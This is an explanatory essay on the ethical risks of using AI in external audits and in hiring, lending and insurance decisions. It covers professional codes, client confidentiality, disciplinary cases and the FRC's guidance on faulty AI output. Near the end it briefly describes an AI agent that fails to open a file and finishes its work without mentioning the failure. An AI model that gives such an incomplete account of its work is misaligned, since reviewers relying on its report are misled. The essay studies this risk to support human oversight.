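# Ethical risks of adopting artificial intelligence in auditing and business: bias, accountability and professional duties

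## How audits and business decisions work, and where AI enters them

Accounting firms now use artificial intelligence (AI) to help check companies' published accounts, and companies use it to help decide whom to hire, whom to lend to and which insurance claims to pay. Outsiders depend on both kinds of judgement, and many of the ethical concerns are the same. A tool may be wrong, nobody may be able to explain its output, it may treat one group worse than another, and it may be unclear who is accountable for any harm. How much each concern matters depends on the decision, especially on who bears the consequences of a mistake.

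### The external audit

A company's managers prepare its financial statements, the yearly account of what it earned, owns and owes. Investors and banks rely on those statements but have no right to check the company's stock themselves, and managers whose bonuses depend on profit have a motive to overstate it. Most countries therefore require listed companies, and many large private ones, to have an external audit, in which an independent accountant examines the statements and publishes an opinion on them. The purpose of the audit is to raise users' confidence in the statements, according to the 2010 edition of the standard ISA 200 in Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance*. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK's audit regulator, reports that more than 130 countries use the international auditing standards or base their own on them.

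Internal auditors work for the company, test its controls and report to its board and managers. They may use the same software as external auditors, but they do not publish an opinion for investors.

The PCAOB regulates the auditors of listed companies in the US. Its standard *AS 1000* requires an auditor to obtain reasonable assurance that the financial statements are free of material misstatement, whether from error or fraud, and then issue a report with an opinion. A misstatement is material if it is large or important enough to change a reader's decisions. Auditors often start from a rule of thumb of about 5% of pre-tax profit, which would be £1 million for a company with £20 million of pre-tax profit. A smaller error can still be material, for instance if it hides the breach of a loan condition.

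The auditor begins by working out where material misstatements are most likely. In the UK, the FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 315 (Revised July 2020)* (2020) covers this step. At the wholesaler, the auditor might worry that managers booked January's sales in December to hit a target, or that they still value unsellable sofas at full price. The rent bill is probably accurate. The auditor then gathers audit evidence on the serious risks, such as signed delivery notes, written confirmations from customers, bank receipts and a count of the stock.

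Checking 200,000 invoices by hand would take far too long, so auditors have traditionally tested a sample. Suppose 1% of the invoices are fictitious. At the average invoice of £2,000, that makes £4 million of false sales, four times the threshold. The probability that a random sample of 60 invoices would miss all the fictitious ones is 0.99^60, or about 55%. With a sample of 300, it falls to about 5%. Auditors do better than this because they deliberately pick out large and odd items and combine several tests, but some chance of a miss remains. That is one reason an audit gives only "reasonable" assurance, which the FRC describes as high but not absolute. There is no formula for when the evidence is enough, so auditors have to use their professional judgement.

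Weighing the evidence also takes professional scepticism, which means questioning and testing evidence before accepting it. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1015*, an older US standard that AS 1000 has replaced, the auditor presumes neither that managers are dishonest nor that their honesty is beyond question. If the wholesaler's sales director explains that a delivery note is missing because the customer collected the goods, a sceptical auditor asks for the gate log. At the end, the engagement partner, who leads the audit and answers for it, signs the opinion. UK rules call this person the Responsible Individual. The audit does not relieve managers of their responsibility for the accounts, as an older FRC edition of ISA 200 states.

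AI's most obvious appeal is in sampling. In an interview reported in *KPMG says AI auditors nearly as good as humans* (Ingham, 2026), Cath Burnet, head of audit at KPMG UK, compares sampling to dipping a fishing net into a river, and AI testing of every transaction to putting a net right across it. The comparison is fair for sampling error, since a computer that compares all 200,000 invoices with delivery and payment records leaves none unexamined. But a fictitious sale with a forged delivery note may still match, and if 1% of the genuine invoices fail to match for innocent reasons, someone has to investigate about 2,000 exceptions. With full coverage, auditors use their judgement to design the test and follow up the exceptions rather than to choose the sample.

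### Hiring, lending and insurance claims

Missing a misstatement is the more dangerous audit error, and it mainly harms people who did not hire the auditor, such as investors who overpaid for shares, banks that lent too much, and staff who lose their jobs when the company fails. The audit firm may face fines and lawsuits, but these come later and are less certain. A false alarm takes up the company's time and adds to its fees. The harm from errors is similarly uneven in business decisions about individuals, and the imbalance is easy to quantify in lending.

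Suppose a lender earns £600 on a £10,000 loan if the borrower repays, and loses £6,000 on average if the borrower defaults. The loan is worth making only if the chance of default, p, satisfies 600(1 − p) > 6,000p, which means p must be below 1/11, or about 9%. A lender following this rule rejects applicants who each have a 10% chance of default, although nine in ten of them would have repaid. The rule is rational for the lender, but the applicants who would have repaid go without a loan. The lender never learns which ones they were, because it observes repayment only on the loans it makes.

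Hiring is a more extreme case. An employer with 1,000 applicants for ten jobs loses little by rejecting a good candidate if another good one takes the job. The rejected candidate may lose months of pay and seldom learns the reason. A bad hire costs the employer directly, so employers have far more reason to look for bad hires than for good candidates they rejected.

Wrongly paying an insurance claim costs the insurer and, through higher premiums, its other customers. Wrongly refusing one harms a policyholder who has already paid for cover and may be dealing with a burnt house or a hospital bill. Claimants are better placed than job applicants in that they hold a contract and know that the insurer refused them, but contesting the refusal takes time and money, which they may be short of.

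In each case, one kind of error affects the organisation that chooses and adjusts the AI tool much more than the other does. A tool can perform well by that organisation's measure and still harm the people affected by its errors.

### Fixed rules, learned scores and generative AI

People use the word "AI" for software that works in quite different ways, and the risks differ accordingly.

A fixed-rule system applies conditions that a person wrote down. The wholesaler's auditor might have a program flag every journal entry (a line recording a transaction in the books) above £50,000 posted on a Sunday. Anyone can read the rule and check whether the program applied it. But the rule catches only what its writer thought of, and a fraudster who knows it can avoid it by posting on a Monday. Many specialists would not call such a system AI, but firms often include one in products they sell as AI.

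A machine-learning system learns patterns from past data and usually returns a score. For example, a lender can train one on 100,000 old loans to estimate a new applicant's chance of default from income, debts and payment history. In auditing, similar methods rank transactions by how unusual they look. MindBridge, whose software KPMG has been adding to its audit platform, combines machine learning with statistical and rules-based analysis, according to the trade publication The Accountant. A high score is a reason to look at a transaction, but it does not establish that anything is wrong, and it often comes without an explanation that a person could check.

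Generative AI produces text or other content from a prompt, and in this field it mostly means large language models. An auditor can give such a model 300 property leases and ask for a table of their renewal dates. The model can produce the table in minutes, but any wrong dates may be hard to spot because the table reads well throughout.

An AI agent pursues a goal over several steps and has some freedom to choose them. The Trusted Professional's *KPMG Further Integrates AI Agents Into Its Audit Platform Clara* describes agents as programs that interact with their surroundings, collect data and make decisions to reach goals that people set. An agent asked to check the wholesaler's December sales might pull the invoices, find that some delivery notes are missing, draft a request for them, compare what comes back and write up a conclusion. A reviewer has to check the agent's steps as well as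 its conclusion, because a wrong choice early on affects everything after it.

### How much of the decision the tool takes

AI systems differ in how much of the decision they leave to a person, and we cannot tell this from the technology alone. *The Ethical Implications of Using Artificial Intelligence in Auditing* (Munoko, Brown-Liburd and Vasarhelyi, 2020) sorts them by this difference, using a division from the accounting firm PwC.

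- Assisted AI supports a person who still makes the decision, generally within a procedure that already existed. One of their examples is software that transcribes customers' calls.
- Augmented AI shares the decision. It learns from data and from its users, and it allows work that people could not do before. An auditor who lets a model rank every transaction and then investigates the top of the list is working this way.
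- Autonomous AI decides and acts without help, adapting to new situations, because people have delegated the decision to it. They mention drones that inspect stock in remote places.

They argued that the ethical risks grow along this scale. With augmented AI, it is already hard to say whether the user, the firm or the software's developer should answer for a bad decision. With self-learning systems, they feared a "responsibility gap", in which no person seems fairly answerable for a harm. They also predicted that routine jobs, such as requesting evidence from the client and filing it, would pass to augmented AI under an auditor's review. Later, the client's system and the auditor's might communicate directly, and after enough rounds of use, firms might cut back the review. A tool could therefore shift gradually from augmented to autonomous without anyone deciding that it should.

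Munoko and colleagues argued that if an auditor always does what the algorithm recommends, the algorithm is effectively autonomous, even though accounting firms stress that a human makes the final judgement. This seems right, and it means that a firm cannot classify a tool from its design documents alone. Somebody also has to look at what users do with the output.

The rate at which a reviewer disagrees with an AI tool can help show whether the reviewer is checking its recommendations properly, but only alongside an independent estimate of the tool's error rate. If a reviewer accepts all 500 of a tool's recommendations and the tool is wrong 2% of the time, about ten of those were mistakes, and the reviewer was almost certainly not checking properly. If the tool is wrong once in 10,000 times, a careful reviewer would very likely have accepted all 500 too.

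### Adoption in late 2026

Of the four largest accounting networks, known as the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), EY has published the largest figures. On 7 April, EY (2026) announced that it was building a system of multiple agents into EY Canvas, the platform on which its audit teams work. Canvas serves 130,000 staff on 160,000 audit engagements in more than 150 countries and territories, and processes over 1.4 trillion lines of journal entries a year. EY described AI as embedded in all phases of the audit at once, and expects the agents to support all audit activities by 2028. The figures measure the reach of the platform, but not how often teams run the agents, on which tasks, or how many mistakes reviewers find. They therefore do not establish the trade press's interpretation, as in Accounting Today's *EY embeds AI agents into audits*, that every EY audit will now use agents.

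KPMG's equivalent, KPMG Clara, dates from 2017. In April 2025, KPMG announced that it was deploying agents in Clara for more than 95,000 auditors (KPMG, 2025). The agents' tasks included substantive procedures, which test for misstatements directly in balances and transactions. On its web page *AI and technology*, the firm now counts all of those auditors as users of Clara's AI. In November 2026, its US firm launched a newer version, KPMG Clara intelligence, which places specialised agents inside individual audit procedures and can analyse full sets of transactions. The firm plans to use it in all its private company audits from 2027, according to Umesh (2026) in *KPMG launches AI-enabled audit platform in the US*.

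Jones and Highley (2026), in *AI – the future of audit*, found a growing divide between the largest audit firms in the UK and smaller ones. The six largest have embedded AI across a range of audit functions, while much of the rest of the market is waiting, unsure about the costs, the regulatory risks and the effect on teams and careers.

The most ambitious use so far is a KPMG trial called Project Exponential. Earlier in 2026 the firm ran more than 100 AI agents through every phase of an audit of an unnamed company in the FTSE 250, an index of mid-sized UK listed companies, alongside its normal audit of the same business. Two partners, a director, senior managers and junior accountants built the system over four months and operated it. *KPMG trials AI agents to audit UK-listed FTSE 250 company* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the agents gathered and analysed data, documented their work, proposed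 next steps and drafted findings. Burnet said the AI went deeper than the human team in several areas and asked "better questions". In one instance an auditor had to step in because an agent had failed to match regulations with the company's documents.

Daily Pioneer's *KPMG runs first end-to-end AI audit of UK-listed firm* (2026) reports that KPMG did not use the trial to sign off the accounts, and that PwC has tested full AI audits alongside ordinary ones.

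Burnet told Ingham that the AI audit lined up with the normal one "in most cases". That is encouraging, but it is the firm's own assessment of a single company, and two audits that agree could both have missed the same misstatement. KPMG wants to extend the trial to as many as 20 larger audits. Burnet cautioned that few companies have data clean enough for this and that the technology cannot yet handle thousands of audits. *KPMG says AI asks "better questions" than auditors during trial scheme* (Kobie, 2026) also reports the second limit.

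The agents in the trial count as augmented on the scale that Munoko and colleagues used. Staff set their objectives, supplied information from earlier audits, checked the work as it progressed and approved the results. But the team was hand-picked, had built the system itself and was watching it closely. An ordinary audit team working to a deadline in 2027 may well check less. The adoption numbers that EY and KPMG have announced don't include how often reviewers overrule the agents, which would show whether this is happening.

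## What accountants' professional codes require when AI is used

An accountant who stops checking an AI tool's work is still responsible for that work under the profession's ethical codes. Most of these codes follow the International Code of Ethics for Professional Accountants, which the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) writes. A national body such as ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales, includes the IESBA Code in its own rules and can discipline members who break them. The rules apply to accountants inside companies as well as auditors. Many of the people who choose AI tools for decisions about loans and jobs, such as a lender's data scientists or a retailer's recruiters, have no equivalent duties.

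In *More Accountants Say AI is Profession's Biggest Ethical Challenge*, Bramwell (2026) reports that ACCA, a global accountancy body, found a sharp rise in the number of finance professionals who rank AI as the profession's leading ethical problem.

### The five principles

The Code has five fundamental principles: integrity, objectivity, professional competence and due care, confidentiality, and professional behaviour. CCAB's *Consultative Committee of Accountancy Bodies draft statement to the accountancy profession* (2026) applies them to AI. CCAB is the joint committee of five UK and Irish bodies, including ICAEW and ACCA. The statement is a consultation draft, but the principles already bind members of the five bodies.

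Integrity requires accountants to be straightforward and honest. They must also not knowingly be associated with information that is materially false or misleading, or that was provided recklessly. The recklessness provision matters most with AI. An accountant who forwards an AI-generated tax memo without reading it may not know that it cites a nonexistent rule, and so has not lied. Under CCAB's interpretation, however, passing on AI output without adequate validation can still be reckless.

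Accountants who discover that they have put their name to misleading information must take steps to dissociate themselves from it. They can do this by correcting a report or withdrawing from it, whatever software produced it, so this duty doesn't support CCAB's conclusion that they should use AI systems that let people contest the output and obtain redress. Fairness to the people affected is a better argument for a right to contest decisions.

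Objectivity requires judgement free of bias, conflicts of interest and undue reliance on other people, organisations or technology. CCAB asks accountants to check the sources an AI tool quotes and to avoid prompts designed to produce a biased answer. If a finance director asks a model for all the reasons unsold sofas need no write-down, it will probably supply a persuasive list. The list may look like independent support for a view the director already held.

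Competence and due care require accountants to keep their professional knowledge up to date and act diligently. CCAB takes this to include being able to explain an AI tool's material limitations to a client. It wants accountants who use AI agents to limit what the agents may do, monitor them and have a way to stop them.

Professional behaviour requires accountants to comply with the law, act in the public interest and avoid conduct that discredits the profession. Under this principle, CCAB includes complying with data protection and intellectual property law, and fully checking AI output before it goes to a court or into a public document. Confidentiality raises its own difficulties, which are discussed at more length below.

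### The 2023 technology revisions

IESBA amended its Code of Ethics in April 2023 to address technology. IESBA's *Final Pronouncement* (2023) describes revisions that apply to any current technology and, as far as possible, to future ones. The revisions add guidance on competence, confidentiality and complex circumstances, and tighten the independence rules on providing technology services to audit clients.

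The ethics provisions took effect internationally on 15 December 2024, and the independence provisions apply to audits of periods beginning on or after that date. Australia's standard-setter, the Accounting Professional & Ethical Standards Board (APESB), issued its version on 20 June 2024 and brought it into effect on 1 January 2025, according to APESB's *Technology*. In the UK, each professional body sets its own date. ICAEW's Council approved the changes on 26 March 2025, and they came into force on 1 July (ICAEW, 2025).

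The most practical part of the revisions concerns when to rely on a tool's output. Accountants who intend to use such output in preparing or presenting information must judge what steps to take, if any, to guard against bias and against association with misleading information. Those who serve clients must decide whether the use is appropriate for its purpose. ICAS's *IESBA revises Code of Ethics to respond to transformative effects of technology*, a summary by the Scottish institute, gives the factors to consider:

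- what the technology will do
- how heavily the accountant will rely on its output
- whether the accountant, or an expert within reach, can understand, use and explain the technology and its fitness for the purpose
- whether anyone has properly tested and evaluated it for that purpose
- past experience with it, and whether people generally accept its use for the purpose
- how the organisation oversees its design, operation, monitoring and updating
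- the controls on its use, including who has access
- whether the inputs are appropriate, including the data and the decisions that users make along the way.

An accountant at the furniture wholesaler might use a language model to list the renewal dates in 300 property leases, which are needed to calculate what the company owes. If the rent on a lease is £100,000 a year, missing five committed years leaves out £500,000 of payments, before discounting. Two such mistakes would reach the £1 million materiality threshold, so the accountant needs to be far more careful than if the model were only sorting the leases into folders. A vendor's test on American contracts is weak evidence of how well the model reads Scottish leases. The inputs may also be incomplete, for example if nobody uploaded the side letters that changed some of the terms.

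Suppose the accountant compares 60 of the leases with the model's table and finds two wrong dates. At that rate, the 240 unchecked leases would contain about eight more errors. It would then be sensible to check the rest, or at least every lease with a high rent. But the accountant did not get the figure of 60 from the Code's factors, and could not use them to determine whether ten would have been too few.

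Some of the factors are also less helpful than they look. If many firms adopt a product at the same time, its general acceptance may show only that each firm assumed the others had tested it. The factor about explanation is hard to apply to large language models, because almost nobody can trace why a model gave one particular date. It is more workable if explanation means describing what the tool does, how well it performed in tests and where it tends to fail, which a trained accountant can do.

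According to IESBA (2025), the 2025 edition of the Code includes new rules for accountants who use an external expert's work. The rules take effect on 15 December 2026.

Under the revisions, accountants in complex circumstances should also tell their organisation about inherent uncertainties and watch for changes that might affect their judgement. A software update can be such a change, because if the vendor replaces the model in March, test results from January are for a model no longer in use.

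### Threats and safeguards

The Code's method for applying the principles is called the conceptual framework. The accountant identifies threats to compliance, evaluates them and then addresses them.

Identifying a threat means finding a circumstance that could lead the accountant to breach a principle. The Code has five categories, and CCAB gives AI examples of each:

- A self-interest threat arises if a firm relies on an AI tool to cut costs at the expense of quality. ICAS adds the case of an accountant who lacks the knowledge to use and explain the tool.
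- A self-review threat arises if accountants use a system that they helped to design, with no independent oversight.
- An advocacy threat arises if an accountant uses AI to produce forecasts that favour a client by overstating its performance.
- A familiarity threat arises if people rely too much on a system that their own firm helped to build.
- An intimidation threat arises if someone presses an accountant to use prompts that lead to a particular answer, or to meet a deadline by skipping the checks.

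CCAB lists a sixth threat, taking over management's responsibilities at an audit client, which is a matter for the independence rules. Its familiarity example uses the Code's term more broadly than normal, since the term normally refers to a long or close relationship with a client or employer. Deferring to software is closer to what psychologists call automation bias, which needs a different remedy. A firm can deal with an overly close client relationship by moving the partner to another audit, but this doesn't help when every partner uses the same tool.

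The accountant next evaluates whether each threat is at an acceptable level. A threat is at an acceptable level if a reasonable and informed third party, weighing the same facts, would probably conclude that the accountant complies with the principles. In this evaluation, the accountant considers the firm's existing training and controls.

If a threat is too high, the accountant can remove its cause or apply safeguards, actions that reduce the threat to an acceptable level. CCAB suggests safeguards such as internal controls and outside assessments of the AI tool. If neither approach works, the accountant must decline or stop the activity.

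CCAB (2026) published six fictional draft case studies alongside the statement. Each includes questions under the five principles but doesn't name the threats, so readers have to identify them. In the second case, a partner at a mid-sized firm uses a newly acquired AI platform to audit the retailer Advanced Widgits Retail. The platform, which is meant to analyse every transaction, has marked a pattern at certain stores as high risk, which suggests that the company may have recorded revenue wrongly.

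The engagement manager cannot tell the retailer's finance chief why the system flagged the transactions, except that it found them anomalous. The platform has also captured incomplete data from parts of the client's custom software. Junior auditors now look only at what the AI flags, and the team documents its work less thoroughly. The client's data is stored on cloud servers, and the engagement letter (the contract for the audit) does not fully address the security of that data.

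At least two self-interest threats arise, one because the firm has just paid for the platform and wants to use it, and another because the team does not understand it well enough. The juniors' behaviour is automation bias, or a familiarity threat on CCAB's broad definition. The finance chief's frustration with the "black box" could become an intimidation threat if it pushes the team to drop a finding that may be right. Nothing suggests the firm designed the platform, so a self-review threat does not arise.

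The incomplete data is probably the most serious problem. Suppose the retailer's ledger shows £80 million of revenue but the platform captured only £74 million. The platform would report no anomalies in the other £6 million, which is six times a £1 million materiality threshold, because it never examined that revenue. No informed outsider would accept this as full coverage. The unexplained flag is less serious because an auditor can investigate a suspicious sale without knowing why the software picked it.

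The team should compare the platform's totals with the ledger, store by store, and test the missing revenue by other means. CCAB recommends testing the flagged transactions manually and having an experienced auditor review every AI risk assessment. The juniors could also write down their own view of the risks before they see the AI's list. If the team cannot get complete data for some stores, the partner should stop relying on the platform for those stores. That would satisfy the duty to discontinue without requiring the firm to resign from the audit.

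CCAB's action plan for the case starts with a meeting to address the client's concerns. This seems too early, because the finance chief is responsible for the revenue figures in question and, if dishonest, could use a detailed account of what triggered the flag to prepare answers. The partner should first find out whether the flagged sales are genuine and how much data is missing.

### Client data in AI tools

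The revised Code defines confidential information as any material, in any form, that is not publicly available. According to ICAS, accountants have to protect this information when they collect, use, transfer, store and lawfully destroy it. An AI tool can make this harder at each stage.

In its draft, CCAB tells accountants never to enter client data into an AI tool without specific consent, particularly if the tool may keep the data for training or put it in the public domain. It also advises them to use only business versions that guarantee privacy and do not train on users' data. Taken literally, the consent rule applies even to a model that runs on a firm's own servers and deletes everything afterwards. EY's audit platform alone serves 160,000 engagements, so firms will usually obtain consent through a clause in the engagement letter. To count as specific, the clause should at least name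 the kind of tool, its purpose and who will hold the data.

Deleting the firm's own copy may not be enough, because a supplier may keep the prompt, the output and a log of both. CCAB recommends reviewing how long the outside system keeps data, whether deletion is secure and whether the firm is sending more than it needs to. In the retailer's audit, a model that extracts lease dates needs the leases but not the payroll file in the same folder.

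In CCAB's first case, an accountant who is finance chief of a manufacturer has two weeks to draft a three-year strategy, and has staff enter company reports and financial data into the free version of a popular AI tool. The resulting draft includes recommendations about competitors that seem to draw on non-public information. The case leaves open whether the model made this information up or a competitor's employee carelessly entered it into the tool. If an employee did, the manufacturer's own figures could reach its rivals in the same way.

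In CCAB's third case, a large accounting firm wants to train its own language model. Its technology team proposes using clients' accounts and contracts to generate "synthetic" records with the same statistical patterns, then training the model on those records. The team argues that this preserves confidentiality because the model is never given the real data.

CCAB rejects the argument, citing guidance from the FRC. Under the IESBA Code, a firm needs the client's authorisation before it uses confidential information to develop technology. Generating the synthetic records involves processing the originals, so the firm needs authorisation for that step, however different the final dataset looks. The FRC has also clarified that accepting a client's permission does not break its rule against gifts and favours from audit clients.

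Synthetic data can still reveal confidential information. Suppose a firm audits only two ferry operators, of equal size, and the synthetic records preserve their average profit margin of 15%. The operator with a margin of 10% can work out that its rival's is 20%. CCAB mentions this kind of inference and a small risk that real records leak into the synthetic set.

The FRC would allow a firm to create synthetic data without authorisation if it bases the data on patterns that its staff have observed over years of experience. A stricter rule for computers is reasonable, even though staff also learned those patterns from client files, because a computer can preserve exact figures for thousands of clients, while a person remembers rough tendencies.

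It is less clear how explicit the permission must be. ICAS reports that a general authorisation is enough for some purposes, such as a contract term that lets a firm use client information for "internal training". It also reports that IESBA meant this phrase to cover training AI systems as well as staff. A client who signed such a term years ago probably thought it covered only staff, so CCAB's recommendation that firms ask existing clients to opt in, instead of assuming their consent, is better. For more specific uses, the revisions set out what an accountant might tell the client, preferably in writing.

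Careless disclosure can also have legal consequences. Malhotra's *Upper Tribunal observes that uploading confidential documents into open source AI tools* discusses a 2026 immigration judgment that criticised legal representatives in two cases for their use of AI. The tribunal observed that uploading client documents to open source AI tools waives confidentiality and legal privilege, the right to keep communications with a lawyer out of court. The label "open source" is confusing, because what matters is who receives the documents, and a firm can run open-source software on its own machines without sending data to anyone. The judgment concerned lawyers, but auditors often hold copies of legal advice their clients have received about lawsuits, and CCAB lists loss of privilege among the risks of public AI tools.

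### Telling clients about AI

Clients who have agreed to the use of their data may still not know how much of the work AI did. CCAB advises accountants to state in the engagement letter how they use AI. It also suggests being open about the tools, the prompts and how much they relied on the output. APESB goes further in one respect, advising accountants to declare any use of AI and to disclose the AI methods behind reports in fields such as valuation and forensic accounting (Tse, 2025, *Ensuring accountants' compliance with new technology revisions*).

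A statement that the firm "may use AI" is of little use to a client. It would be more helpful to say that a model read 300 leases and that staff compared 60 with the originals, corrected two dates and then checked the rest. The client could then judge how much the result depends on the model and whether the checks were adequate.

Email programs, spreadsheets and search engines now contain AI, so declaring every use would make the important ones hard to find. Accountants could instead disclose only the uses where a mistake by the tool might change their conclusion. In an audit, the engagement letter goes to the company and not to the investors who rely on the opinion, so CCAB's advice would leave those investors no better informed.

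CCAB followed its own advice and disclosed that it had used AI to draft the statement. Its ethics group gave several AI tools an earlier CCAB statement as a template, links to the IESBA Code, material from the professional bodies and a first draft of its own. The group combined parts of the tools' drafts and revised the result, and technical specialists at the five bodies reviewed it. CCAB accepts full responsibility for the content and says it used AI partly to provoke discussion.

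This is a better disclosure than most clients are likely to get, but CCAB does not name the tools, reproduce the prompts or report what errors the reviewers found, so readers cannot tell how much the review mattered. The published draft still has "took" for "tool" and "beach" for "breach". Language models rarely make such slips, so human editors probably introduced them, and reviewers missed them over several rounds.

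### Disciplinary cases

Gaetano (2026), in *False info, real problems*, reports that even the world's largest accounting firms have not brought false AI output under control. According to Tse, APESB says that professionals have faced sanctions for using inaccurate information produced by AI. But accountants are hard to find among the published cases, and the best-known UK tax case involved a taxpayer who represented himself.

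Marc Gunnarsson, a web developer, had received £12,918 in coronavirus support for the self-employed. The tax authority, HMRC, wanted it back because he had been working through his own limited company. The day before the hearing in May 2025, he filed a written argument that cited three earlier tribunal decisions in his favour. HMRC searched its databases and found that none of them existed. Gunnarsson removed the citations the same day and accepted at the hearing that he had used AI.

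In *HMRC v Gunnarsson* (2025), the Upper Tribunal ruled against Gunnarsson because he had not been self-employed when he claimed. The judges did not consider him "highly culpable" for the false citations. He had no legal training, was short of time, may not have realised that the cases were fictitious and did not have the duties of a regulated lawyer or other professional representative. They added that people who represent themselves are still responsible for the accuracy of what they submit, and that the tribunal may take inaccuracies very seriously in an appropriate case.

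An accountant who filed the same document for a client could not rely on most of those excuses. ICAEW's *Use of AI criticised in tax case* (2025) presents the decision as a reminder to check AI answers on tax. In a later case, a former restaurateur, also a taxpayer rather than an adviser, used invented AI material in a dispute with HMRC over more than £51,000. He lost his appeal but avoided contempt of court, according to City AM's *Tax judge criticises 'fabricated AI cases' cited in appeal against HMRC*.

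Lawyers already have a disciplinary precedent in *SRA v Kumar*, a decision of the tribunal that disciplines solicitors in England and Wales. Pilkington's *AI, Integrity, and the SDT* examines the decision and its implications for lawyers who use AI.

The most widely reported case about an accountant involves cheating. The Irish Times' *KPMG partner in Australia fined over using AI to pass AI test* (2026) reports that KPMG Australia fined an unnamed partner A$10,000 for uploading training materials to an AI platform to help answer questions in an internal course on AI. The partner also had to retake the test. HCAMag's *KPMG partner fined over AI exam breach* adds that the partner is a registered company auditor and will pay the fine through a reduction in future income.

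Monitoring tools that KPMG introduced in 2024 had helped it find 28 cases of staff using AI in internal exams since July 2025. Better monitoring finds more cheating, so the figure does not show that cheating has become more common. International Accounting Bulletin's *KPMG Australia penalises partner* describes widespread cheating on internal tests at the firm between 2016 and 2020, before generative AI was in general use. Ho's *U.S. Audit Regulator Disciplines KPMG Australia for Cheating by its Auditors* reports that the US regulator fined the firm $450,000 in 2021 over such conduct.

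City AM's *KPMG partner fined for using AI to cheat on internal training* quotes Andrew Yates, the firm's chief executive, as saying that "some people breach our policy" given how common the tools are. He said KPMG was looking at ways to strengthen the self-reporting regime. The firm also plans to publish the number of AI cheating cases separately in its annual results.

The partner's conduct raises questions of integrity and professional behaviour, and of confidentiality if the training materials were not public. The case does not show how a professional body would treat an accountant who honestly relied on a wrong AI answer. The firm itself imposed the A$10,000 penalty, so the amount does not indicate what a regulator would impose.

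### Whether general principles add anything

These requirements arguably just tell accountants to be honest and check their work, which they already had to do. The profession's own bodies partly agreed. ACCA and CA ANZ's *Joint response to IESBA ED Proposed Technology-Related Revisions to the Code* (2022) described the existing principles as robust enough for the ethical challenges of technology, but supported the revisions. In November 2022, an IESBA working group reported that technology had seen no "revolutionary turn" that would significantly affect the Code's relevance, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on the 30th of that month.

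The working group's conclusion has held up better than its timing would suggest. The duty not to pass on information recklessly covers an invented tax case as well as a guessed figure. General wording also helps because a rule written in 2022 for the software of the time might not have covered AI agents. ICAEW's *Impact of technology* gives this as the reason for basing the revisions on principles.

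A stronger form of the objection is that the principles are too vague to settle disagreements. If one accountant checks ten of the 300 leases and another checks 100, both can cite the Code's factors in their defence. CCAB's case studies have the same weakness. For instance, they include the question of whether the team understands the system well enough, but don't specify what the team would have to know.

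The objection is much less convincing where the Code contains a definite rule. In CCAB's third case, the technology team had a plausible argument for using client data without asking, but the requirement for authorisation overrode it. Professional duties can also change how seriously a tribunal treats the same mistake, as the reasoning in *Gunnarsson* suggests. Accountants will have to look to auditing standards and their firms' own rules to decide how much checking is enough until disciplinary decisions provide some examples.

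## When AI output is reliable enough to be audit evidence

How closely auditors should check an AI tool's output depends on how often the tool is wrong and how they will use the output. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), written for the technical teams that develop AI tools inside audit firms, covers both. According to the FRC's accompanying announcement, *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), no other audit regulator had issued such guidance, and the FRC was not responding to failings it had found in audits.

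The guidance sets no maximum error rate, so firms have to judge how much confidence each use of a tool requires. If they rely on the output as audit evidence, they also have to judge how much evidence it provides and how good it is. Even if a tool copies every delivery date correctly from the wholesaler's records, the evidence may be weak, because a dishonest sales director could have entered false dates.

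### Deficient output, misuse and faulty methods

The FRC sorts the risks to audit quality into three categories: deficient output, misuse of output and non-compliant methodology.

Output is deficient if it is not good enough for its purpose. The fault may lie in the language model or in another component, such as the software that reads scanned documents. Auditors can also cause the problem. In one of the FRC's examples, an auditor uploads last year's memo as background, and its out-of-date facts lead the tool to leave out things that now matter. In another, an auditor asks a tool to assess each of a company's controls separately and combine the results. The auditor does not ask about weaknesses that the controls share, so the overall assessment may be too favourable. For example, three controls over payments can each look sound even though they all depend on the same manager's password.

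Misuse means an auditor draws the wrong conclusion from sound output. The FRC imagines a tool that checks contracts for leases and summarises the relevant clauses. An auditor who mistakes this for a summary of the whole contract may miss another obligation that the company should have set money aside for, such as cleaning up a site. Testing the tool before release would not reveal this problem because the tool works as designed. In ICAEW's *How helpful is FRC’s guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026), Daniel Clark, chair of the institute's technology faculty board, calls misuse particularly tricky because staff must learn both to use the software and to question it.

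A methodology is non-compliant if the firm's instructions allow an audit that falls short of the standards, even when the tool works and staff use it as instructed. For example, a firm might tell its teams to accept a model's risk score for each customer's debt in place of a written confirmation from the customer. Every team that followed this instruction would collect too little evidence.

### Five faults in a language model's output

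The FRC lists five ways in which a language model's output can be deficient. The wholesaler's audit could include all of them:

- Hallucination is fabricated information. The model cites a letter from the bank confirming the year-end balance, but the bank never sent one.
- Omission leaves out something that the output should include. A summary of the board minutes doesn't mention that a customer is suing the company.
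- Distortion changes the meaning or emphasis of real information. The minutes record that the company "may" breach a loan condition, and the summary describes a breach as unlikely.
- Faulty reasoning produces a conclusion that the evidence does not support. The model infers that the goods left the warehouse in December because the customer paid for them in early January.
- Inconsistency is an unexplained conflict within the output or with earlier output. The model puts the loss on unsold sofas at £1.2 million in one table and £2.1 million in another.

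Some of these faults are harder to find than others. A reviewer can expose the invented letter by asking to see it, and can compare the two sofa figures on the same page. An omission leaves nothing in the summary to check, so the reviewer has to go back to the minutes, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary. It is just as hard to notice when an agent fails to open a file and finishes its work without mentioning the failure, because the conclusion looks complete and the reviewer has no reason to ask about the file.

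### How errors grow across an agent's steps

Suppose an agent takes ten steps to check the wholesaler's December sales and gets each one right 98% of the time. If a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another, the chance that all ten steps are right is 0.98^10, or about 82%. With fifty steps, it falls to 36%. To get all ten right 98% of the time, the agent would have to get each step right about 99.8% of the time.

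Real errors are unlikely to be independent. If badly scanned files cause most of them, they will cluster in the same audits and leave more of the others error-free. The chance of ten correct steps could then be as high as 98%. It cannot fall below 80%, because ten steps with a 2% chance of error each can produce errors in at most 20% of audits. The 82% figure is therefore close to the worst case for an agent with this error rate.

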